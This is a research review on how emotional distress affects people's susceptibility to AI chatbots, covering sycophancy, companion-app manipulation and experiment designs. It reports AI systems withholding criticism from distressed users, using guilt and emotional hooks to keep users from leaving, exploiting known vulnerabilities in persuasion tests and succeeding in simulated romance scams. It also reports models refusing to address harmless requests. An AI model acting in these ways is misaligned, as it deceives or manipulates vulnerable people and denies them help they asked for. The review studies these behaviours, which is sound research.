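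As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone does not explain the errors. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that companies may have better ways to combine warmth with accuracy. They also say their tests could overstate the risk if users rarely combine personal disclosures with factual questions.

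### Withheld criticism

Newer models show a similar pattern without any special training. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on the narrator's actions, then received the same post as if the user had written it. In the second case, the models left out 28% to 46% of the criticisms they had made in the first.

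Part of that drop may have occurred because only the first prompt asked for an opinion. The researchers avoided this problem in a comparison that changed only the user's mood. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8, so mentioning any emotion accounted for much of the effect.

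Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior changed little when a background note described the user's mood, but it withheld criticism 16 percentage points more often when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

The researchers also used 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. Unhappy users mostly got evasive answers rather than agreement. GPT-4o had disagreed with about 38 of the opinions when judging them independently. For these, distress increased the share of responses that took no position by 58 percentage points, and anger by 63.

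Anger had no such effect on accuracy in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, and *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) found that frustrated wording did not make any of eight voice models less robust. A test with one emotion and one task is therefore a poor guide to other emotions and tasks.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't show whether distress makes sycophancy more likely, because they compare topics, and people can discuss relationships or spirituality calmly.

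Most of the models in these 2026 tests still became more agreeable or evasive when the user expressed emotion. But companies replace models quickly, and the results for Opus suggest that a successor may behave differently.

### Manipulative tactics

There is less evidence on whether models manipulate upset people more. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade simulated people with different personalities. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o's use of manipulative emotional appeals scored 1.80 with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones. Even when the goal was harmless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 1.29 to 1.77 when the researchers told it about the target's vulnerabilities.

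This shows that the models could exploit a known weakness, but the sensitive target's profile mentioned susceptibility to guilt, so the model barely had to work out what to try. The profiles also described lasting traits, whereas a chatbot talking to a newly bereaved person would have to infer their current state from what they write.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, in 1,000 simulated scenarios. The models used flattery and encouraged dependence most when giving emotional support. But their total scores across 15 manipulative tactics were higher in conversations about life plans, purchases and civic issues. This counts against the assumption that emotional conversations draw the most manipulation. The study doesn't isolate the effect of distress, because the conversations also differed in subject, and the total scores include flattery,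 which many people would not call manipulation.

### Scripted users and AI judges

The users in all these experiments were artificial. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the user sent the same messages whatever the model replied, whereas a real person might calm down, argue or leave. Real distress can also be harder to detect, for example when someone mentions a funeral only in passing. Simulated users can respond to what the model writes, but they may elicit more manipulative tactics than real people do, as they did in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

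In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.82 on whether a reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to help, but only between 0.31 and 0.55 on aspects of empathy, such as whether the reply validated the user's feelings. Human raters also disagreed with one another about empathy, so replacing the AI judge with people would not fully solve the low agreement on empathy.

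Differences between conditions are probably more reliable than the scores. Shin and colleagues used two AI judges, which gave the neutral replies quite different averages (18.6 and 27.9), but their estimates of the effect of distress differed by only a point. Neither judge's scores show what a distressed person would do after reading the reply.

### When agreement does the same harm

A chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with them. For example, it can acknowledge that a worker is exhausted and still point out that their savings will run out in six months. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes validating a person's emotions from endorsing their interpretation of events, and warns that a warm tone can make the two hard to tell apart.

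An agreeable chatbot goes along with what the user already thinks instead of steering them toward an aim, as a manipulative one does. But agreement can do the same harm when the user relies on the chatbot as a check before doing something risky. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a panicked saver to move their money, and the saver asks a chatbot whether this is wise. If the chatbot agrees, the saver loses as much as if it had been working for the fraudster.

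Agreement can also entrench a false belief. *Position* (2026) describes reports of users who were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, while the chatbot kept affirming their delusional explanation. According to family members, the users came to count its supportive language as evidence that they were right. Agreement does little harm when a user's plan is safe or the user would have ignored any objection.

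A persuasion test can miss this harm if it only compares people who talked to the chatbot with people who had no conversation. Suppose that 40% of burnt-out workers would quit without advice, 40% would quit after a chatbot agreed with them, and 25% would quit after a candid answer. The test would show that the agreeable chatbot has no effect, even though a candid answer would have kept another 15% of the workers from quitting.

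Sycophancy might protect some users from manipulation. If a company instructs a chatbot to sell annuities and a grieving widow says she doesn't want one, a chatbot that avoids contradicting sad people may stop pressing her. In that case, a test on calm people would overestimate the chatbot's effect on her.

### Models that become more careful

If a model responds well to distress, calm tests would also be more likely to overestimate how much it manipulates people in emotionally charged settings. Aquilina and colleagues simulated conversations with users who became gradually more distressed, some of whom had a delusion. When users had no delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 began directing them to sources of help while distress was mild, and did so in nearly every reply once it was moderate. When users had a delusion, these two models confirmed it in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with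 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller models.

Yet GPT-5.5 was also one of the models that endorsed rash decisions more when the user was distressed. It is cautious with a user in a mental health crisis, but apparently not with a tired worker asking about a job.

Models can also be too cautious with distressed users. *EmoRSS* (2026) added expressions of distress to 124 harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the distress but did not address the request in 34 cases, and Qwen3-8B did the same in 36. Such replies are unlikely to manipulate anyone, but they leave users without the help they asked for.

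A model's response to distress can offset any greater susceptibility in the person or add to it. Suppose a sales conversation moves calm people by 5 points and would move distressed people by 10 if the model behaved the same way. If the model is gentler with distressed people and this cuts the effect by two-thirds, the effect falls to about 3.3 points, and a study of calm people would overestimate it. If the model instead presses them harder and this raises the effect by half, the effect is 15 points, three times what a study of calm people would find.

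A company could also override a model's caution by instructing it to make the sale. Neither Shin and colleagues nor Aquilina and colleagues gave their models a sales target, so their results don't show whether the more careful models would stay careful if instructed to sell.

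## Studies of people who bring real emotions to AI

Tests with scripted users can show how a model responds to distress, but not whether its responses comfort or mislead people. Researchers have also studied people with something personal at stake, such as a quarrel, a breakup, a health problem or an attachment to a chatbot.

Many people bring personal matters to AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

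Someone who asks for advice may be calm, and most of the experiments below did not include people in crisis. But their participants cared more about the subject than most people care about a policy issue such as farm subsidies.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. Some users become deeply attached, and when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions resembling grief. Most of the companies behind these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how such apps respond when a user tries to leave.

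The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges of small talk. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies the chatbot sounded hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described holding the user back by force.

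GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the goodbye came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit therefore measures how readily the apps manipulate a new user making small talk. They might behave differently towards someone who has confided in them for months.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

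| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay, saying "I need you" | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint drew about 16 times as many messages as the peaceful farewell, but the ratio is that large mainly because people wrote almost nothing after the farewell. The hint kept them only 82 seconds longer. The comparison also favours the manipulative replies, because a hint invites an answer while wishing someone a peaceful day closes the conversation. An innocent question, such as whether the user wanted a recipe before leaving, might also have kept people for a minute. Without such a reply for comparison,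 it is unclear how much the emotional content added.

Participants rated how angry, curious, guilty or pleased they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the extra time after the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not for extra time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after the extra conversation, so a heated exchange may have caused some of the anger they reported.

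Anger made people write more to Jessie, but it did not necessarily make them stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. A company that measures success by the number of messages would count an angry complaint as a success, even if the user left immediately afterwards.

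The lack of guilt may be due to the setting. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually arises in close relationships, and these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But curiosity about an unfinished sentence doesn't require attachment, and ten more minutes of conversation create little attachment. The plea "I need you" was the least effective of the five tactics with these near-strangers. Nobody tested it on someone who had talked to the same companion every night since a divorce, and it could rank much higher with such a person.

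The tactics also differ in how much they put people off. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined using the app. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint, which was the most effective tactic in the chat experiment, did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

### Advice on users' own conflicts

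Jessie's users had no history with her, and the outcome did not affect their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past, such as a time when they had excluded someone. Each person had eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

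People who talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour.

Neither chatbot was neutral, so these figures combine the effects of agreement and criticism. Suppose a neutral conversation would leave people at 4.5 on the scale. If the agreeing chatbot left them at 4.7 and the critical one at 3.7, the gap would be one point, and criticism would have caused most of it. In the previous section's tests, many models agreed more with distressed users. To estimate the effect of that agreement on people, researchers would need to add a group that talks to a neutral chatbot.

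In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply from an AI. The effects were larger than for people's own conflicts, at 2.07 points on being in the right and 1.34 points on willingness to repair the relationship. If people feel more strongly about their own quarrels, the hypothesis that calm studies underestimate manipulation would predict the opposite. One plausible reason for the result is that people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and made up their minds long ago.

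But personal involvement is only one of several possible explanations for the smaller effect, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. The researchers took the imagined conflicts from Reddit posts where readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong and GPT-4o had disagreed. The real conflicts varied from person to person, and the conversations could go in any direction.

Strong emotion may also have been rare. Cheng and colleagues describe interpersonal conflict as a high-stakes concern, but they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. A quarrel that someone can calmly summarise for a survey differs from an ongoing one. The researchers found that personality, demographics and attitudes to AI did not change the effect, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. They did not measure how upset people were about the conflict, so their conclusion covers lasting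 traits but not temporary states.

Participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. They rated its answers 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it for similar questions. Many also described it as objective or fair. Someone who consults an agreeable chatbot after an argument might therefore return to it after the next one, so even a modest effect could recur many times. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

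### One conversation after a breakup

A chatbot's influence can also help people in pain. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot called overit with 254 adults who had been through a breakup. About half had a single conversation with it, typically lasting 20 minutes, and the others only answered surveys.

The chatbot first asked what had happened. It then looked for a harsh belief, such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and suggested other ways to see the breakup. Menzel and colleagues expected that a model told to comfort and challenge people at the same time would mostly comfort them, so they gave the chatbot separate instructions for each stage. They also used a second model call to check whether it had challenged the belief.

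Distress initially averaged about 36 in both groups. A week later, it had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group. After a month, it was 9.8 and 7.3 points below the starting level. The gap narrowed because the survey group kept improving, so the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was already under way.

About a third of participants did not complete the one-week survey. The comparison group had nobody to talk to, so any sympathetic conversation might have helped. People in the chatbot group also saw their own distress score, presented as a measure of recovery, which may have influenced their later answers. The trial is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can help than that challenging beliefs is the reason it helps.

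The chatbot tried to change people's beliefs about themselves by reasoning with them openly, which is persuasion rather than manipulation. A rule against chatbots influencing distressed users would forbid this too. But if a heartbroken person can let go of a harmful belief after 20 minutes, a dishonest chatbot might be able to instil one. Menzel and colleagues had no reason to test that, and an ethics board probably wouldn't have allowed it.

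They also checked whether the chatbot's effect depended on how distressed people were at the start, as it should if strong emotion raises susceptibility. They found no significant difference (p = 0.101), but with only 171 people completing the one-week survey, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable one. The participants' breakups were also 17.8 months old on average, and almost a third of them were in a new relationship, so few can have been as distressed as someone whose partner had just left.

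### Following advice about serious problems

A conversation can affect what people do as well as how they feel. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

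The 16-point gap is hard to interpret as a difference in persuasiveness, because the groups received different advice. Trying a new kind of yarn is a different act from talking to a manager about workload, and nobody knows how many people would have done either without the chatbot. The figures are also self-reported.

The results by severity are more relevant to emotional use. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems and least likely to follow advice about problems they described as very severe, though 62% of people in the very severe group still said they had followed it. This resembles a pattern that Loewenstein's theory allows, in which moderate fear moves people to act but extreme fear paralyses them.

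However, a severe problem doesn't always come with strong emotion. Someone who has lived with a serious illness for years may discuss it calmly, while someone else may be frantic about a job interview. People with severe problems may also have a doctor or counsellor whose advice they prefer. More demanding advice seems less likely to have put them off, because participants followed advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming about as often as other advice.

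Luettgau and colleagues also asked participants about their mood before the conversation. Researchers could use such data to check whether people who arrived in a worse mood were more likely to follow the advice. This would still be a correlation, but it would involve a temporary state.

The advice was mostly sound. A safety filter caught the potentially harmful messages, 0.09% of the total, before anyone saw them. The researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution and avoided the intensive or crisis-driven use that has caused the most concern. The high rate at which participants followed the advice shows that many people act on what a chatbot tells them about their own lives, which studies using a petition or a $1 stake cannot show. It doesn't show that people would follow bad advice, since following good advice is sensible. Acting on the advice brought no lasting gain in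 well-being over a chat about hobbies.

### Days and weeks with the same chatbot

A single conversation leaves little time for attachment to form. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in September, followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person.

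With all three versions of the chatbot, participants felt closer to it with each session, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Familiarity therefore seemed to matter more than personal information, which fits the small effects of personalisation in the persuasion experiments. The study had no group without a chatbot, though, so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions five times. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of people who dropped out after starting, who may have liked the chatbot less.

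After the first session, people who used either personalised version of the chatbot were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know you can feel intrusive. But the version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, and the researchers note that its different instructions may explain the result.

In the pilot study of 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers instructed it not to do this in the main study. This protected participants but also removed a behaviour that could make a chatbot more influential with someone who is upset. Developers of companion apps may not give their models this instruction. Even without the escalation, participants at the end of the week were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts.

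Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The study also compared 31 chatbot users who scored as psychologically vulnerable with 47 who did not. The vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their social lives, although a comparison this small could miss a moderate difference.

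One of the trial's questionnaires came close to measuring a hot state, because people reported how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Those who wanted such contact more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). General loneliness did not predict how humanlike Replika seemed. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better.

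A present need for company may therefore matter more than being a lonely person, and persuasion studies that measure only lasting traits would miss its effect. But seeing a chatbot as humanlike is different from obeying it, and Replika was not being used to persuade anyone. The study also did not manipulate people's need for company, so those who felt it may have differed in other ways, such as being more imaginative.

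People assigned an AI companion may also respond differently from people who seek one out. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. This result is reassuring about people who never asked for an AI companion, but it is weak evidence about people who download one after a bereavement.

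Guingrich and Graziano also describe a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Those who talked longer were somewhat lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. Participants had to talk for at least five minutes a day but chose how much longer to stay, so loneliness could have led to the longer conversations, or the other way round.

Unlike the chatbots in the studies above, the AI in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) was trying to exploit the relationship. The study compared AI and human operators in simulated romance scams over a week. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

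This large difference emerged from a relationship that developed over days, which a test of one short conversation cannot reproduce. But the experiment compared two kinds of operator, not the two emotional states in the hypothesis. The AI may have succeeded because people grew fonder of it, or because it wrote better messages. Trusting someone after a week is also very different from being in love with them, and researchers cannot ethically ask participants for their savings.

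### Distress in everyday conversations

Trials exclude many people in acute distress, but records of ordinary use include them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes Anthropic's automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in December 2025. Anthropic looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 300,000 such conversations. At the same volume, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

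So small a share hardly changes an average effect. Suppose that a chatbot moves most people by 5 points and severely vulnerable people by 50. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable person, the average is:

299/300 × 5 + 1/300 × 50 = 5.15 points

A study that included no vulnerable people would measure an average effect of 5 points, close to the true average, but it would miss an effect ten times as large on the people in 300,000 conversations a day. An average across all users is therefore a poor measure of this risk, and developers would need to estimate the effect on vulnerable people separately.

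One in 300 is probably too low an estimate of how many users are in a hot state, because it counts only severe vulnerability that the conversation reveals. About 40% of the interactions concerned software development, so the share is presumably higher on a companion app. The Gallup figures are much larger because they count people who have ever asked for advice, whether or not they were upset. If someone asks Claude about a breakup once and about spreadsheets 299 times, the survey counts them as having asked for advice, but only one of their 300 conversations in the logs is about the breakup.

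### Why records of use cannot isolate emotion

In Anthropic's data, conversations with signs of vulnerability or similar risk factors were more likely to be disempowering. Distress may make people easier to influence, but distressed people also talk about different things, which could explain some of the link. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the potential for disempowerment varies greatly between subjects and is minimal in software development.

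The topic of a conversation can produce the association. Suppose that 5% of conversations about relationships and 1% of those about software are disempowering, regardless of the user's state.

| | Distressed users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about relationships | 800 | 200 |
| Conversations about software | 200 | 800 |
| Disempowering conversations | 42 (4.2%) | 18 (1.8%) |

Distressed users have more than twice the rate of disempowering conversations, even though distress has no effect within either subject. Researchers could compare people who discuss the same subject, but this would only partly solve the problem. In conversations about relationships, a calm person might ask what to buy for an anniversary, while a distressed person might ask whether to move out tonight.

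Manipulation can also cause the distress that seems to have made a user vulnerable to it. A chatbot that convinces someone that their family is plotting against them will distress that person. Researchers who look for vulnerability and disempowerment in the same conversation will find both, and may conclude that the vulnerability came first. Assessing the user's opening message separately would help, but a conversation with the chatbot the day before may already have caused the distress.

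The bias could also hide a real effect. If distressed people are easier to sway but the model responds to them more gently, as some models did with scripted users, their conversations could look no worse than anyone else's.

Surveys have similar problems. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may look for a companion, or the companion may replace other company. Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no increase in loneliness among people assigned to use Replika, which favours the first explanation for light use over three weeks. About 93% of the Gallup respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most young people who use AI as a companion presumably have friends as well.

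Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing the same people before and after they start to use a chatbot. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after that person first posted in a Replika forum. They then matched these people with similar users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all, and calculated:

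estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among matched users

For example, if language about loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among matched users, the estimated effect would be 3 minus 1, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting the matched users' change removes any trend that affected both groups, such as a seasonal rise in loneliness. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between the groups.

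Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to comparison groups. The users also expressed more grief and wrote more about other people. Expressing more grief could mean that someone feels worse, or that they have finally begun to talk about a death. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots and heard about both comfort and over-reliance.

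This method cannot control for events in Replika users' lives around the time they started using the app. If many of them downloaded it because a marriage had just ended, their posts would have become lonelier even without the app. Matched users with the same history of posts but intact marriages would be a misleading comparison. Joining a forum where people discuss their feelings could also change what someone writes without changing how they feel.

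Even a perfect estimate of Replika's average effect on loneliness would not show whether lonely users are easier to sway than others. Finding that out requires a test for an interaction effect, which ordinary chat logs can't provide because users decide when to open a chatbot and what to ask it.

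## Designs for testing persuasion under real emotion

To test for that interaction effect, researchers have to randomise how people feel, when they talk to the chatbot, or how it behaves, all of which users or circumstances normally decide. They have already tried most of the necessary methods, though usually to answer other questions.

### Inducing emotion before a conversation

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to an emotion induction or a calm activity and then to a manipulative or neutral chatbot. Random assignment isolates the effect of the induced emotion on susceptibility. Kircanski and colleagues varied emotion this way with a rigged game, but used advertisements instead of a chatbot.

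Film clips are a common way to induce emotion. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues analysed 45 studies with 6,675 participants in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (2019) and described clips as one of the most effective methods. Inductions of all kinds change mood by about one standard deviation on average, but results vary widely between studies. The emotion a clip induces may also be unrelated to the persuasion being tested. If people watch a clip about a shipwreck and then hear a pitch about their savings, they may discount the feeling because it has nothing to do with the decision.

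Recalling a personal experience can produce a more relevant emotion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month, then randomly assigned them to discuss it for five minutes with an AI or another participant. The study had no calm group, because everyone recalled something emotional, and the AI was meant to support people rather than persuade them. The same procedure could test susceptibility to manipulation if some people recalled an ordinary afternoon instead and some of the chatbots had a hidden aim.

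The main weakness of any induction is that the emotion is mild and soon fades.

### Recruiting people who are already upset

Researchers can find people with stronger emotions in a clinic waiting room or among callers to a debt helpline. If they randomise how the chatbot behaves, they can measure its effect on people who are feeling real emotion. Comparing that effect with the effect on calm volunteers is harder, because the callers also differ from volunteers in income, health and other respects.

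Randomising when people talk to the chatbot would help. For example, researchers could recruit people whose insurance claims had just been rejected, then randomly assign half to talk to the chatbot that day and half to talk to it six weeks later. The two groups would be alike on average when the bad news arrived, so any difference in the chatbot's effect would come from what changed in those six weeks. That includes how strongly people felt, but also any advice they got from friends.

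Recruiting people soon after the upsetting event matters in this design. The breakup trial by Menzel and colleagues recruited people with real distress, but on average almost 18 months after the breakup. The most upset people are also the least likely to join a study, so even fast recruitment would miss some of them.

Shi and colleagues recorded each person's preference before assigning a partner, and found that people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. A distressed person assigned to a chatbot may therefore respond differently from one who sought it out. Other researchers could also record preferences before assignment with almost no extra effort.

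### The same person, calm and aroused

A phone app can ask people how they feel several times a day and sometimes offer a short conversation, both when they report high arousal and when they are calm. If each person talks to a neutral and a persuasive chatbot in both states, researchers can compare each person's responses across conditions, which removes the influence of lasting traits.

Moments still differ in more than emotion. Someone may be most upset late at night, after a drink or an argument, and any of these could affect their judgement. Randomising the chatbot at each moment gives a fair estimate of its effect in each emotional state, but it can't show that emotion caused the effect to differ between states.

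Wei and colleagues provide a partial precedent, since each of their 24 participants had four conversations. They always revealed the use of body signals after the second conversation, because participants could not become unaware again. Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive afterwards, but because the order was fixed, tiredness or practice could also explain the drop. In a phone study, anyone who notices a hidden aim in the first conversation will be warier in the next three. Researchers would need to use a new topic each time and delay the full explanation for weeks.

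### Deception at an unannounced time

Volunteers could agree to let someone try to mislead them harmlessly within the next three months, without knowing when or how. They would report their mood each day. The attempt would come on a random day, and researchers would explain it soon afterwards. This design would keep attention and suspicion closer to everyday levels than a laboratory session does. However, people who volunteer to be fooled may be unusually confident, and the advance notice may make them careful.

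Yu and colleagues ran their unannounced scam without seeking separate consent, whereas *Love, Lies, and Language Models* offers a design with more consent. Its participants agreed to a week-long study of online relationships but didn't know that one of their two partners was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

The study provides little evidence about susceptibility because its final sample was only 22 people. The compliance rates of 46% and 18% correspond to about ten people and four. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so the difference in requests may explain part of the gap.

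### Trials over weeks

Guingrich and Graziano cite evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, so a single session can't test how susceptible an attached user is. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which covered one shopping session, notes in its limitations that further sessions might either strengthen persuasion or make people more sceptical.

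*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the necessary trial. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to create five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

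Some effects changed over the month in ways that would not have been visible in a single session. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

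Nobody in these trials tried to exploit the attachment. Researchers could add a persuasive request in the last week and test whether it works better on people who had used the relationship-seeking versions. Switching everyone to the same version just before the request would help separate the effect of attachment from the effect of a charming chatbot.

Long trials randomise only some of what happens in them, which weakens them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomised the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice for four weeks, but not how long they talked. Dropout is also a problem. About 91% of those who started the long trial by Kirk and colleagues finished it, but ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the *Love, Lies, and Language Models* study left.

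### Privacy-preserving analysis of real conversations

Companies could study people in acute distress without recruiting anyone. An automated classifier would label each opening message as calm or distressed, and staff would see only totals for large groups. Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations is a precedent for the automated part. To isolate a cause, a company would also have to randomise something, such as whether the model warns users before discussing a large payment. It could then compare the warning's effect on calm and distressed users.

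Errors in classifying users as distressed or calm would hide part of any difference between the two groups. In an invented example, a chatbot moves calm users by 5 points and distressed users by 12, and 100 of every 1,000 users are distressed. The classifier correctly labels 80 of them but also labels 90 calm users as distressed. The average effect is then 8.3 points in the group labelled distressed and 5.2 in the group labelled calm, so a true gap of 7 points appears to be about 3.

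Conversations also rarely show what people did next. Even if no employee reads the messages, users have not agreed to an experiment. Companies should therefore test only changes they expect to be safe and ask permission before testing any others.

### Simulated users

Simulated users, like the scripted ones in the tests by Shin and colleagues, let researchers study how a model treats someone in a state that would be unethical to induce in a real person. Their weakness is that a simulated user's change of mind is only another model's output.

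Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, measured how misleading simulated participants can be. They showed messages about climate change and plastic use to about 1,200 real people, simulated copies of those people, and invented characters. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the copies ended 7.5 points higher than the real people on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change, and the invented characters ended 11.1 points higher.

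Researchers can't correct this by dividing every simulated result by a fixed number, because models can also err in the opposite direction. When Shen and colleagues asked models to predict how far real people's beliefs would move, the models systematically underestimated the changes.

Simulated users may even rank persuasion tactics wrongly. Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated interactions to choose four persuasion strategies for their main study. In that study, the strategies that left simulated users with the strongest beliefs tended to leave real people with the weakest, although with only four strategies this could easily be chance. Researchers can therefore use simulated users to find models that press distressed people harder, but they need real people to test whether the pressure works.

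### A full experiment

One experiment could test the third premise, that strong emotion raises susceptibility, using mild worry about a small sum of money:

1. Each participant earns a £5 bonus in a short task. They rate their mood, read about two invented savings accounts and rate from 0 to 100 which is the better place for the bonus. One account charges a fee. The descriptions state that neither account protects the money from a coming draw, in which everyone has the same small chance of losing £1.
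2. A random half watch a clip in which frightened customers describe a bank failure, followed by a noisy countdown to the draw. The others watch a narrator give the same facts and see the time of the draw in plain text.
3. As an induction check, participants rate their valence, arousal, fear and anger.
4. Everyone has five exchanges with a chatbot, with the countdown or the plain text still on screen. A random half of each group get a neutral chatbot that repeats the descriptions of both accounts without recommending either. The others get a manipulative one that exaggerates the danger and falsely says that the account with the fee is safe from the draw.
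5. Participants rate the accounts again and decide how much of the bonus to move to the account with the fee.
6. The researchers call off the draw. After 15 minutes of a calm activity, participants rate their mood and the accounts again and can reverse the transfer.
7. The researchers explain the deception and pay everyone the full £5. A week later they ask how people feel and whether they still believe any of the false claims.

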